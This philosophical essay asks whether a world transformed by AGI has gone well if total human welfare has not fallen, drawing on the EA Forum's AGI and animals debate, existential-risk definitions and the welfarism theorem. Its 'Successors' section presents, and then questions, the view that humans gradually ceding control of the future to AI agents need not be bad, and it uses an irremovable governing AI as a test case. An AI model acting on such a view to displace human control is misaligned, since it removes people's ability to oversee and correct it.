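# Whether a drastically transformed world can count as going well if total human welfare has not fallen

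## The question and the argument behind it

People who write about advanced artificial intelligence often ask whether it will "go well" for humanity without saying what would count. In *If AGI goes well for humans, will it go well for (wild) animals?* (March 2026), Simon Eckerström Liedholm defined things going well for humans as humans ending up at least as well off as they are now. He meant the net outcome, so gains can make up for losses, and he noted that the world could therefore change drastically and still meet the definition. People could lose their jobs, their governments and most of their customs, and things would still have gone well for them if their lives were no worse overall.

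Whether that verdict is right is a question in ethics and political philosophy, and most parts of it are much older than worries about AI. One view is that a society's arrangement of power, work and custom is good or bad only because of what it does to people's lives. The opposing view is that a world can get worse even if nobody's life gets worse.

Eckerström Liedholm is a biologist and strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, an organisation concerned with the welfare of wild animals. He wrote his definition for the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), in which users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he took to be AI that "matches or surpasses human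 capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks". He defined what it means for AGI to go well for humans so that he could move on to his main subject, the animals, whose chances of a good outcome he put at about 30%.

He chose this definition because it made the question manageable, and he admitted that it is a poor match for what he would intuitively call going well. By this definition, a world can go well even if it is what he called a "mediocre world", about as good for humans as the present one. People may also judge how things went by comparing the outcome with their values, and some people's values include the treatment of animals, so a world full of suffering livestock might go badly for humans simply because it goes badly for animals. He therefore stipulated that human frustration over animal suffering doesn't count. That was sensible for his purpose, since the two halves of the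 debate statement would otherwise overlap. But the meaning of "well off" doesn't determine which of people's concerns count, so he had to choose them himself.

His wording also shifts. The definition is about humans being "well off", but a few lines later he describes the changed world as "roughly as desirable for humans" as the one before AGI. "Desirable" is the broader term. Suppose a woman's life goes exactly as well under rulers she cannot vote out as it did under rulers she could. She may still want the vote back, for reasons unrelated to how well her own life is going. Those reasons count against the new regime if a desirable world is one that people have reason to want, but not if it is only one in which lives are good. He probably meant nothing by the change of word, and he says that he spent only a few days on the post. But anyone who wants to argue that good lives settle the matter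 has to rely on "well off" rather than "desirable".

### What others in the debate meant

Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, had already asked in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) whether "goes well for humans" meant a specific outcome, such as humans being in control, or just the absence of human extinction. He also asked whether it would matter if AGI were aligned, meaning that it acted in accordance with human values, but humans had lost their power. One commenter, titotal, liked the phrase because it presupposed so little: "just that we have AGI and humans are doing fine".

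In the end Tremlett left the meaning of "going well" open. In *AGI & Animals* (2026), the main discussion thread, he told participants that it might mean that humans still control their AI tools, or that more beneficent machines have replaced humans. The second example is ambiguous. If machines replace humans only in government, the result can count as going well under Eckerström Liedholm's definition, provided that the people they govern do well. If they replace humans altogether, no humans are left to be well off, and it is hard to see how the outcome could have gone well *for humans*, however good the machines' own lives may be.

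Lee Wall set a much stricter standard in Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), a live discussion held in the same week. He held that AGI has not gone well for humans if it concentrates power, takes away people's agency over the future, or locks in current values so that nobody can revise them later. These conditions do not concern how pleasant or successful anyone's life is. Wall also predicted that many people who seemed to disagree about animals would really be using different definitions.

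Alistair Stewart, who works at the Center for Reducing Suffering, wrote that a world that has gone well should have no intense human suffering, and perhaps no moderate suffering either. He added that humans should probably still be empowered, both as a species facing AGI and in relation to one another, with no political elite determining how everyone else's life goes. Stewart generally rejects moral aggregation, the practice of adding up what happens to different individuals, and wrote that "Even AGI Omelas is not an instance of AGI going well". Omelas is the city in Ursula K. Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child.

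Shorter comments in the main thread raised other considerations. The user MaxRa took "goes well for humans" to include going well for human values broadly, allowing for their further refinement. Whitney Peng wanted food and water distributed according to basic need before wealth. Federica Monte started with "better than the status quo", which is close to Eckerström Liedholm's test, and then asked whether things would have gone well if people lost their autonomy to an AGI that ended factory farming.

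These forum comments, some only a line long, give a reasonable list of what people want to add when told that being well off is enough: control, an end to the worst suffering, a fair distribution, and room for values to improve. It would be unfair to treat them as worked-out theories.

### How much change, and change in what

Some of the debaters had an enormous change in mind. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) argued that the only plausible futures are one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligent AI makes the world "radically weird", with digital minds, molecular nanotechnology and Dyson spheres (structures built around a star to capture its energy).

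The more usual standard is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2016 by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Most people who came across it apparently pictured far too small a change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser tried to correct them by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. Those measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

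Measuring transformation by well-being causes a small difficulty, because a society whose well-being stayed the same would not count as transformed, and the question of whether its transformation had gone well could hardly arise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions of transformative AI. Allan Dafoe's avoids the difficulty because it covers advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and power can change hands while people's lives stay as good as they were.

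Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own account has even less to do with welfare. They suggest that transformative changes are all practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity is one of their examples, because an attempt to get rid of it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. They also follow Verbruggen in holding that irreversible change creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. When they describe societies as locked in to a path, they explicitly imply nothing about whether the path is good. This is the useful sense of transformation for the present question, because it lets us establish how much a society has changed before asking whether the change was for the better.

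The change is in the society's structure, meaning who decides, who works, and which institutions, practices and kinds of being it contains. Welfare, or well-being, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. A life can be admirable or useful to others without being good in this sense, as may be true of a doctor who works herself into misery during an epidemic. Aggregate welfare is the welfare of many people combined into one figure, which is a total unless specified as an average.

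### The separation claim and its four premises

These terms allow a sharper statement of the thought behind Eckerström Liedholm's definition than he gave, here called the separation claim: structural change affects whether a world has gone well only through its effect on total human welfare. He did not assert this, and he might well reject it, given how poorly his definition fits his own intuition. But it is the natural thing to believe if one wants to conclude that the world has gone well from the fact alone that total welfare has not fallen.

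A person who accepts the separation claim may still care a great deal about politics. If rulers whom nobody can remove tend to mistreat people, they make lives worse and lower total welfare, so she can object to them. But she has no grounds to object once she is convinced that these rulers will never mistreat anyone and that lives are as good as before. Someone who denies the separation claim may still have many objections even if convinced of the same things.

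The argument for the claim has four premises.

1. A world goes well for humans if it is at least as good for them as today's.
2. How good it is for them depends only on how good their lives are.
3. Those lives combine into one total, and only the total counts.
4. The total before the change and the total after it are comparable on one scale.

*W* is the sum of the welfare of each person in a world, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. Premises 2 and 3 imply that *W* alone determines how good the world is for humans, and that more is always better. Premise 4 says that *W* after the change and *W* today are the same kind of quantity, so they can be compared. By premise 1, the world has gone well if *W*(after) ≥ *W*(today). Structure affects this inequality only by raising or lowering the individual *w*'s. Any two futures with the same total must therefore receive the same verdict, however differently people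 in them live and whoever governs them. This is the separation claim.

The "if" in premise 1 has to mean "exactly when", as it would in a definition. Otherwise a world could fall below today's level of welfare and still go well because of its admirable institutions, and structure would then matter in itself. Premise 3, taken strictly, already contains premise 2, since if only total welfare counts, nothing except welfare can. They are listed separately because someone can accept premise 2 and reject premise 3. Such a person holds that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it, a view philosophers call welfarism, but denies that adding is the right way to combine their welfare.

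Eckerström Liedholm's text supports some of the premises better than others. Premise 1 is more or less his definition, and the phrase "well off" suggests premise 2. The only support for premise 3 is his remark that he means the net outcome, and he doesn't say whether he is weighing gains against losses within each person's life or across different people. He takes premise 4 for granted, as does anyone who says that people will be better off than they are now.

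### Four invented worlds

Very small imaginary worlds help to show which premise an objector is rejecting. The numbers in the table below are stipulated. Zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and higher numbers are better lives.

| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average | What is different | Premises at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Ten at 5 | 50 | 5 | (the point of comparison) | |
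| A | The same ten at 5 | 50 | 5 | An AI that nobody can remove makes all public decisions | 2, and also 1 |
| B | Nine at 6, one at 0 | 54 | 5.4 | Nine people gain and one loses everything | 3 |
| C | Twenty at 3 | 60 | 3 | Twice as many people, with poorer lives | 3, and also 1 |
| D | The same ten at 6 | 60 | 6 | New languages, towns, trades and institutions have replaced theirs | 2 and 4 |

All four worlds go well if the premises are true, because total welfare reaches 50 in each. The premises also imply an odd ranking, in which worlds C and D tie for first place even though everyone in D has a life twice as good as anyone's in C.

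The only change in World A is that the power to decide has moved permanently to an AI. Wall would presumably say that AGI did not go well in this world. To say so, he must either deny premise 2 and hold that self-government matters over and above the lives people lead, or dispute the table and insist that nobody living under such an AI could really be at 5. The second reply is compatible with premise 2, because it treats the loss of control as a loss of welfare. World A also gives some reason to doubt premise 1. It is a mediocre world in Eckerström Liedholm's sense, exactly level with today, and one might feel that a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution that leaves everybody where they were has avoided going badly but has not gone well.

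World B is a small version of Stewart's Omelas. Nine people gain one point each and the tenth loses all five of her points, so the total rises by four. Someone can object to this without caring about structure. Her objection is only about who has the welfare, so she can accept premise 2 and reject premise 3.

World C is a problem because its population has grown from ten to twenty. Total welfare has risen by ten, but the average has fallen from 5 to 3. If today's ten people are among the twenty, each of them has lost two points, and the total has risen only because ten newcomers add three points each. Premise 3 allows the newcomers' welfare to offset those losses. It is less clear that premise 1 does, because "them" in "at least as good for them" could mean the people alive today or the people alive afterwards.

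In World D, each of the ten people is better off than before, the gains are equal, and no one has been added. Yet their old languages, towns and trades are gone, and these are plausible examples of things with no functional equivalent. Someone who regrets losing them, while granting that the ten are better off without them, is denying premise 2. Premise 4 is also in question, because people who have come to speak, work and live together in new ways may judge their lives by new standards, and then it isn't obvious that their 6 and today's 5 are on the same scale. Whoever draws up the table supplies the numbers, but in a real case someone has to choose whose standards make 6 better than 5.

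## Going well for whom, and compared with what

According to premise 1, a world goes well for humans exactly when it is at least as good for them as today's. This makes today's world the baseline, and other baselines lead to different verdicts. The premise also leaves out everyone who isn't human. And it concerns only how things turn out, which may not be what people have in mind when they ask whether a change went well.

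### Outcomes, processes and decisions

Suppose a company wants its AI system to make most public decisions. It rigs the referendum, the system takes over, and everyone's welfare rises from 5 to 6. By premise 1 the outcome is good, although the process was fraudulent. If voters had instead chosen the same system in an honest and well-informed vote, and it had governed so badly that welfare fell to 3, the process would have been acceptable but the outcome bad.

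Whether it was right to bring the change about is a separate question, because people can only decide based on what they can know at the time. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines someone helping a stranger across the road. This changes which people later exist, and a century later it leads to a permanent totalitarian regime. The helper did nothing wrong, even though the outcome is terrible.

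A reckless gamble that succeeds is the reverse case. In Tremlett's discussion thread, Tristan Katz put the chance that AGI would go well for animals at about 20%, and said he would not take a bet with a 20% chance of winning everything if he would otherwise lose everything. If the developers of an AGI took a bet like that and won, they would still have been wrong to take it, even though the outcome would be excellent. A fair process doesn't make a decision right either, since a majority can follow the rules and vote to ruin a minority.

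The separation claim is about outcomes, so someone who complains that the company cheated contradicts it only if she thinks the cheating makes the outcome itself worse. Some philosophers do think of outcomes this way. Amartya Sen distinguishes the "culmination outcome", the state in which things end up, from the "comprehensive outcome", which includes how they got there. If comprehensive outcomes are what matter, the rigged world at 6 can be worse than the honest world at 6 even though everyone is equally well off in both, and premise 2 is false.

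In World A, an AI that nobody can remove makes all public decisions. The complaint about this world is different because the AI's rule continues after the takeover, which makes it part of the outcome no matter how honestly it began.

### Four baselines

Suppose a change raises everyone's welfare from 5 to 6. Without the change, ordinary growth and better medicine would have raised it to 7, and wiser choices could have raised it to 50. For simplicity, each version has the same number of people, all equally well off, and their welfare stays permanently at the level it reaches.

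| Baseline | Level | Verdict on ending at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | Well, by 1 |
| What would have happened otherwise | 7 | Badly, by 1 |
| What was attainable | 50 | Badly, by 44 |
| A decent life | Wherever one sets it | Well if the threshold is 6 or lower |

Today's level is the easiest baseline, because people can observe it. But measuring against it credits a change with improvements that would have happened anyway. If a patient takes a drug and feels slightly better, but would have recovered completely without it, nobody would say the treatment went well. The test also gets easier to pass as the present gets worse. If a war lowered welfare to 2 next year, a change that then raised it to 3 would pass.

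For a claim about AGI, the natural baseline seems to be what would have happened without AGI, since we want to know what difference it made. The debate statement was about AGI going well, while Eckerström Liedholm's definition describes a world that has gone well, and one can be true without the other. In the worked case, the world has improved, but the change has made people worse off than they would have been.

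Katz judged a future in which AGI locks in current human values by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. It seemed very bad to him if humanity would have come to care more and more about animals, but not that bad if the movement to help wild animals would have failed anyway. In the same thread, Jim Buhler objected to counting the end of animal farming as a benefit of AI safety work, because the alternative he had in mind, a misaligned AI that kills or disempowers humans, would probably end farming too.

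But this baseline can be far too lenient. A change that leaves everyone with barely above zero welfare has gone well by this standard if the alternative was extinction. The right alternative is also unclear. "Without the change" could mean that nobody ever builds AGI, that somebody builds it twenty years later, or that a less careful developer builds it first.

A fixed threshold avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on present conditions or on the alternatives. Stewart's demand that nobody suffer intensely is one such threshold. But a threshold ignores any difference in welfare that doesn't cross it. If a decent life begins at 8, raising everyone from 1 to 7 fails the test. If it begins at 4, giving people lives at 6 passes, even when they could have been given lives at 50.

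So premise 1 is a defensible account of whether a world has got worse, but it fails in the worked case when used to judge whether AGI has gone well.

This leaves the separation claim mostly intact. All four baselines are amounts of welfare, so someone who gives up today's level can use another baseline and still hold that structure matters only through welfare. Two futures with the same total may then be judged differently because one replaced something better, regardless of who governs in them. But the choice of baseline does affect how much structure can matter indirectly. If the standard is what was attainable, an institution that closes off better futures does enormous harm, even if nobody's life gets worse.

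### When flat welfare is a catastrophe

A world where welfare stays at 5 for ever satisfies premise 1, but many people who study existential risk would count it among the worst things that could happen. They are comparing whole futures, whereas premise 1 is a comparison of welfare levels. Welfare today is also at 5, but it could still rise, and in that world it never will.

Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects the standard definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Two of his categories cover cases where welfare stays flat. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the most advanced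 technology physically possible. This includes plateauing, where progress levels off far below maturity but perhaps somewhat above the present. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but gets little of value from it, or soon loses what it gained. An example would be a civilisation with highly advanced technology and lives stuck at 5.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential". He writes that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, "something that simply locks in the current state would count as an existential catastrophe". He admits that it may seem strange to call a world catastrophic merely for being far short of optimal, but compares it with parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the decision may permanently worsen its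 life. Ord also describes "desired dystopias", which people bring about willingly, such as a world where people never recognise some serious injustice and so never stop committing it.

These definitions are strict. Ord required that "very little remains" of humanity's potential. Convergence Analysis would reserve the term for the loss of the vast majority of it and use another name for smaller permanent losses. The definitions also distinguish destroying potential from keeping it but never using it well. Either could produce a flat line. People may be at 5 because nothing better is possible any more, or because every generation could do better and wastes the chance.

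How large is the loss in the worked case? The definitions that Greaves compares make it possible to calculate an answer. All of them measure the loss against the value of humanity's future, which she identifies with what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An event is an existential catastrophe if

V(before) − V(after) > α × (V(before) − V(extinction)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would be a reasonable figure for α, and that 50% would be too. The definitions differ in what they put in for *V*. With extinction at 0, the worked case comes out as follows.

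- By actual value, humanity would have had 7 and has 6. It has lost about 14% of the value of its future, which is nowhere near a catastrophe.
- By potential, if that means the best future still possible, humanity has gone from 50 to 6 and lost 88%. This is a catastrophe if α is 50%, though not if it is 90%.
- By expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by how probable they are, the answer depends on how likely 50 was. Suppose that, before the change, there was a 10% chance of 50 and otherwise people would have reached 7. Expected value was then 11.3, and the change has destroyed 47% of it. With a 20% chance of 50, it was 15.6 and the loss is 62%. The loss reaches 50% when the chance of 50 is about 12%.

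Greaves prefers expected value, partly because potential, meaning the best future still possible, hardly ever falls. She imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out but has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before, so by this measure little has been lost. Even extinction might leave the best possible future unchanged, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everybody back.

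She also considers defining potential as the value we should expect if humanity acted as well as it could. But many of the feared scenarios, such as permanent dictatorship, are frightening because we expect people not to act well. She thinks any workable definition of "potential" amounts to expected value.

Another of her cases shows that a catastrophe of this kind could go unnoticed. A dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Greaves wants to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that finding out about it later would only be bad news. To get this result, she asks what would follow if people made the discovery, rather than what the discovery would be evidence of, since finding out that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. Life under the dictatorship in her example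 is grim, but the same reasoning applies to a pleasant regime that has secretly closed off every better future.

### Is the best possible future a fair standard?

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a mostly great future is very hard to reach, even if nothing obviously terrible happens. They define a mostly great future as one with most of the value of the best futures that humanity could feasibly achieve. Their main example is a "common-sense utopia", whose people are free, happy, rich and at peace. Such a world might still lose most of the attainable value through a single moral mistake that its inhabitants never notice, such as mistreating vast numbers of digital minds or making almost no use of the resources beyond Earth.

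Part of the argument is that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. If there are five factors and a civilisation achieves 80% on each, it ends up with about a third of the possible value (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This depends on the theory of value. If goodness levels off once everyone is doing very well, the common-sense utopia already has most of the possible value.

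The obvious objection is that almost nothing meets this standard. No marriage, career or country comes near the best it could have been, yet we still say that some of them went well. If almost every future falls short, including ones that nearly everyone alive today would be delighted with, then we learn very little from knowing that a future falls short. The standard may therefore be a poor guide to what "going well" means, even if it is a good measure of what is at stake.

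That seems right to me only as an objection to the best-possible standard, and expected value partly escapes it.

If the chance of reaching 50 was only 5%, humanity loses about a third of its expected value by ending at 6, which is not a catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of 50%. Greaves makes the general point with the opposite idea of an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. If a wonderful outcome was always very unlikely, getting it would be a eucatastrophe, and missing it would be close to the status quo.

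*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposed defining existential catastrophe as the loss of most expected value. In a discussion of the report, one critic called the word "value" opaque and slippery, and said that for Christians, proof that their religion was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. The reply in the report's defence was that the definition does depend on one's moral framework, and should. So two people can agree on every fact about the flat world and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe, because they disagree about how good the lost futures would have been. Greaves notes that a large enough loss of value other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe, but anyone who accepts premise 2 must reject this.

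### Animals

Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something similar. Premise 1 refers only to humans. The March 2026 debate was about what Premise 1 leaves out.

Tremlett first proposed a statement about "other sentient beings" and later narrowed it to animals. Forum users voted by placing themselves on a slider between disagreement and agreement. In *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* (Tremlett, 2026), the statement still said that AGI would "probably" go well for animals, with "probably" meaning 70%. Tremlett dropped the word after a commenter pointed out that it left the slider without a purpose, since someone who puts the chance at 60% should vote no and someone who puts it at 80% should vote yes.

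Forum users wrote eighteen posts for the week, according to *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week*. The EA Forum published the final vote as an image of the slider. Steven Rouk, commenting on the image in Tremlett's thread, saw "a bit of a majority" disagreeing. Votes clustered around mostly disagreeing and slightly agreeing, with a large gap around mostly agreeing.

These votes are weak evidence, because the voters were self-selected and used the slider in different ways. Katz treated his position as a probability. Buhler voted "0% agree" to say that people should believe neither the statement nor its opposite. Dickens, who thought there was about a 70% chance that AGI would go well for animals, wondered whether that put him in the exact middle.

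They also read the "if" differently. Peter Wildeford distinguished a causal reading, in which whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals, from an evidential one, in which we learn only that things went well for humans and ask what that suggests about animals. On the evidential reading, he expected rapid growth and new technology to shift society away from factory farming, but he thought this was far from guaranteed.

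Eckerström Liedholm started from 50%, as someone completely ignorant might, and lowered his estimate to about 30%. His main reason was that AGI is most likely to go well for humans if its makers align it with something close to the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. If the AGI also locked those values in, people could not extend their concern to more animals later.

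He found little sign that developers were giving animal welfare much thought. In a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two explicitly mentioned it. Anthropic has since added a reference to it in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He also expected AGI to be worse for animals if it arrived early, because people would have less time to change their minds first.

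Cheap cultivated meat might end animal farming by accident. But most of his concern was for wild animals, and nobody has an economic reason to help them. An AGI that didn't care about them might even spread them to other planets. For people who give priority to preventing suffering, this risk is lopsided, because the number of animals can't fall below zero but could grow enormously.

His estimate also depends partly on his definitions. For humans, going well means being at least as well off as now. For animals, he required the ratio of positive to negative experiences to be meaningfully higher than today and also above 1, so that the good outweighs the bad. A world in which nothing changes for anyone therefore goes well for humans and badly for animals. He has a reason for the difference, since he thinks animals are not well off now. But if he had set a higher bar for humans, the estimate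 might have been higher. Kevin Xia suggested in the thread that the better AI goes for humans, the more likely factory farming is to disappear incidentally.

The same concern about definitions explains why he set aside human distress over animal suffering. If it counted, and people in a world full of factory farms were so upset about them that their welfare fell from 6 to 4, that world would no longer count as one where AGI went well for humans. Excluding enough such worlds would make the debate statement true almost by definition. Stewart made a similar argument in his comment. He held that AGI going well for humans necessarily leaves many of them wanting to help animals and gives them the means, and concluded that it would go well for animals too.

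Leaving the distress out keeps the question open. But people who are miserable about factory farms really are miserable, so a figure that ignores this is not quite the measure of human welfare that premises 2 and 3 require.

Adding animals to the total also has awkward results. Eckerström Liedholm mentions the worry that, if every sentient creature's welfare counted, very small and very numerous animals could outweigh everyone else. An AGI that took this to its logical extreme might treat the death of all humans as a minor harm if it made the ocean better for copepods, which are tiny crustaceans. Two days after publishing, he added that simulated minds which are neither human nor animal might come to have almost all experiences, in which case neither half of the debate statement would be much of a guide to how the world had gone.

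### Successors

If other beings count, a future without humans may still be good. Greaves says that humans are special among the species now on Earth because they have a high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to develop technology and perhaps settle other planets. If other beings with both traits took over, the replacement of humans "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", whether those beings were a later species, genetically enhanced descendants or artificial intelligence.

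She adds that if AI without sentience took over and humans went extinct, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create many other beings with good lives. Without such beings, it would be one of Ord's desired dystopias, in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel and don't realise how much less valuable the machines are. The impartial verdict therefore depends on whether the successor world contains anyone whose life can go well, and nobody yet knows how to establish that for AI systems.

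Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, defends a milder scenario in which humans survive but gradually lose control. He thinks this is likely to happen even if AI arrives peacefully, and that it needn't be bad. It looks bad to people with a strong loyalty to the human species, but someone with a more cosmopolitan outlook could think AI agents deserve control over the future just as human children do.

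Barnett compares humanity to the eighteenth-century aristocracy. Aristocrats could have tried to hold back the industrial revolution and keep their position for a few more decades. But many of them gained from it as individuals, some became industrialists, and in time they came to care more about the welfare of others than about the dominance of their class. Humans could likewise profit from AI, come to see AI agents as people, and perhaps upload themselves to computers and join them. He concedes that this view is extremely unpopular.

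The comparison with peasants supports Barnett in that a group can lose its power without its members' lives getting worse, and its wish to keep that power is a weak argument by itself. But peasants were clearly conscious, and it is uncertain whether AIs are. The analogy with children is also less cosmopolitan than it looks. Parents usually hand things on to their children gladly because the children are theirs and they have had years to bring them up. Someone who feels no such tie to an AI could accept everything Barnett says about children and still object to handing things on to it.

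That objection appeals to partiality, the idea that we may care more about some beings because of our relationship to them. Bernard Williams defended partiality towards humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who study us carefully and conclude that their part of the universe would be better off without us. In his view, humans who hear this case don't have to weigh it from a neutral position and can reasonably ask which side they are on.

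The standard objection to favouring humans is that racists and nationalists have defended favouring their own groups in much the same way, and that belonging to a species seems no more important morally than belonging to a race. Defenders of partiality can reply that nearly everyone thinks parents may favour their own children, which doesn't imply that other people's children matter less in themselves. This reply works best for modest forms of partiality. A parent may save her own child first, but she may not ruin a thousand other children to make hers slightly happier. Someone who thinks of humanity in the same way could refuse to hand the world over to happier successors, but would still have to give those successors a great deal of weight once they exist.

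## The claim that only welfare matters

According to premise 2, how good a world is for people depends only on how good their lives are. Welfarism is the general form of this view, and its standard definition comes from a critic, Sen (1979). In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen wanted to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes, so he had to separate utilitarianism into its component claims. He defined welfarism as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it, and increases with that welfare. Utilitarians also hold that welfare should be summed across people.

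So every utilitarian is a welfarist, but a welfarist can reject adding up welfare. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) describes several alternatives, including maximin, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. Maximin ranks World B below today's world because one person there has fallen to 0, even though the total has risen.

Welfarism also leaves open what welfare is. Hedonists identify it with pleasure and the absence of pain. Blackorby and colleagues favor a much broader account that includes health, autonomy, liberty, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships, and apply it to whole lifetimes.

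Welfarists value courts and elections only for their effects on people's lives. Sen's well-known observation that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press gives them a strong reason to want both.

Welfarism need not cover all of ethics. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990), one of its defenders, applies it only to judging things by their consequences, so a welfarist can still condemn a rigged referendum whatever its results.

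### The welfarism theorem

Economists have shown that welfarism follows from three conditions that each look modest on their own. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert 2004) traces the result to d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who left it implicit, and Hammond (1979), who stated it explicitly.

The setup has a fixed group of *n* people and at least three possible outcomes. A profile *U* assigns each outcome *x* a list of everyone's welfare in it, *U*(*x*) = (*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ). The conditions apply to an evaluation rule, which turns each profile into a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed.

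- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a ranking for every logically possible profile.
- Pareto indifference: if *U*(*x*) = *U*(*y*), then *x* and *y* are equally good.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if *U*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) and *U*(*y*) = *V*(*y*), then the rule ranks *x* against *y* in the same way under profile *U* as under profile *V*. How people would fare in some third outcome makes no difference.

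The theorem is that a rule with an unrestricted domain satisfies the other two conditions if and only if there is a single ordering ≽ of welfare lists such that, for every profile *U* and all outcomes *x* and *y*,

*x* is at least as good as *y* ⇔ *U*(*x*) ≽ *U*(*y*).

In other words, anyone comparing two outcomes can throw away everything except the two lists of figures.

The proof is easiest to follow with four outcomes. An elected parliament governs in P and Q, and an AI that nobody can remove governs in R and S. Let *a* be the list with ten people at 5, and *b* the list with nine at 6 and one at 0. The proof requires three profiles.

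| Profile | P (parliament) | Q (parliament) | R (AI) | S (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U* | *a* | *b* | anything | anything |
| *M* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *V* | anything | anything | *a* | *b* |

The aim is to show that the rule must rank P against Q under *U* exactly as it ranks R against S under *V*.

1. By unrestricted domain, the rule produces a ranking under *M*, however contrived *M* may be.
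2. *U* and *M* contain the same lists for P and Q. By independence, the rule ranks P against Q in the same way under both.
3. Under *M*, P and R have the same list, so by Pareto indifference they are equally good. So are Q and S. If P is better than Q, R must therefore be better than S, since replacing each outcome with an equally good one can't change the order.
4. *M* and *V* contain the same lists for R and S, so by independence the ranking of R against S is the same under both.

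So *a* beats *b* under a parliament exactly when it beats *b* under the AI. The steps don't depend on these particular lists or governments, so the same reasoning works for any two pairs of outcomes, with a few extra steps if the pairs overlap. The ranking therefore depends only on the lists, and combining all such comparisons gives the single ordering in the theorem.

The theorem establishes premise 3 only if we also assume that more welfare is better, that everyone counts equally, and that adding is the right way to combine people's welfare. A rule that ranked outcomes as better the more miserable everyone was would satisfy all three of the theorem's conditions, and so would a rule that counted one person's welfare double.

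Welfare figures also need a scale. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, imagine two people whose welfare is (40, 70) in one outcome and (50, 50) in another. Someone prefers the first outcome for its higher total. Everyone's welfare then really halves, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), and she changes her mind because she thinks people are now so badly off that the worst-off should come first. If she then switches to a unit half the size, the figures are (40, 70) and (50, 50) again, although nobody's life has changed. She should still prefer the second outcome, but independence requires her to prefer the first, because the figures are the same as at the start. Morreau and Weymark repair the theorem by applying its conditions only to figures on the same scale, but somebody still has to supply that scale.

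### Where structure drops out

Everyone has a welfare level of 5 both today and in World A, where the AI governs. Since each person's welfare is the same in both worlds, Pareto indifference alone implies that the two are equally good.

The other two conditions are compatible with caring about structure. For example, a rule could rank every outcome with an elected government above every outcome without one, and use total welfare only to compare outcomes that are alike in this respect. This rule can handle any profile, and its ranking of two outcomes never depends on a third, so the only condition it violates is Pareto indifference.

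*In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2002) proves a version of the theorem in which the rule may also use information about things other than welfare, such as whether there are democratic institutions. Its independence condition applies only when two profiles match in this information as well as in welfare. That condition alone lets the non-welfare information affect the ranking, but adding Pareto indifference rules this out.

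The theorem should therefore not persuade anyone who thinks World A is worse than today, because she has already rejected one of its conditions. It is more of a problem for people who want a compromise. Suppose someone accepts that today and World A are equally good, but thinks inequality is more worrying under rulers whom nobody can remove. She ranks outcomes by total welfare under a parliament and by the welfare of the worst-off person under the AI. This makes Q better than P, and R better than S. Since P ties with R and Q ties with S, her ranking is circular.

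Blackorby and colleagues concede that their conditions would be much less appealing without a broad account of welfare. If autonomy and liberty are part of a good life, everyone in World A can be at welfare level 5 only if something else has made up for losing them. A broad account therefore makes it easier to believe that the welfare figures include everything that matters.

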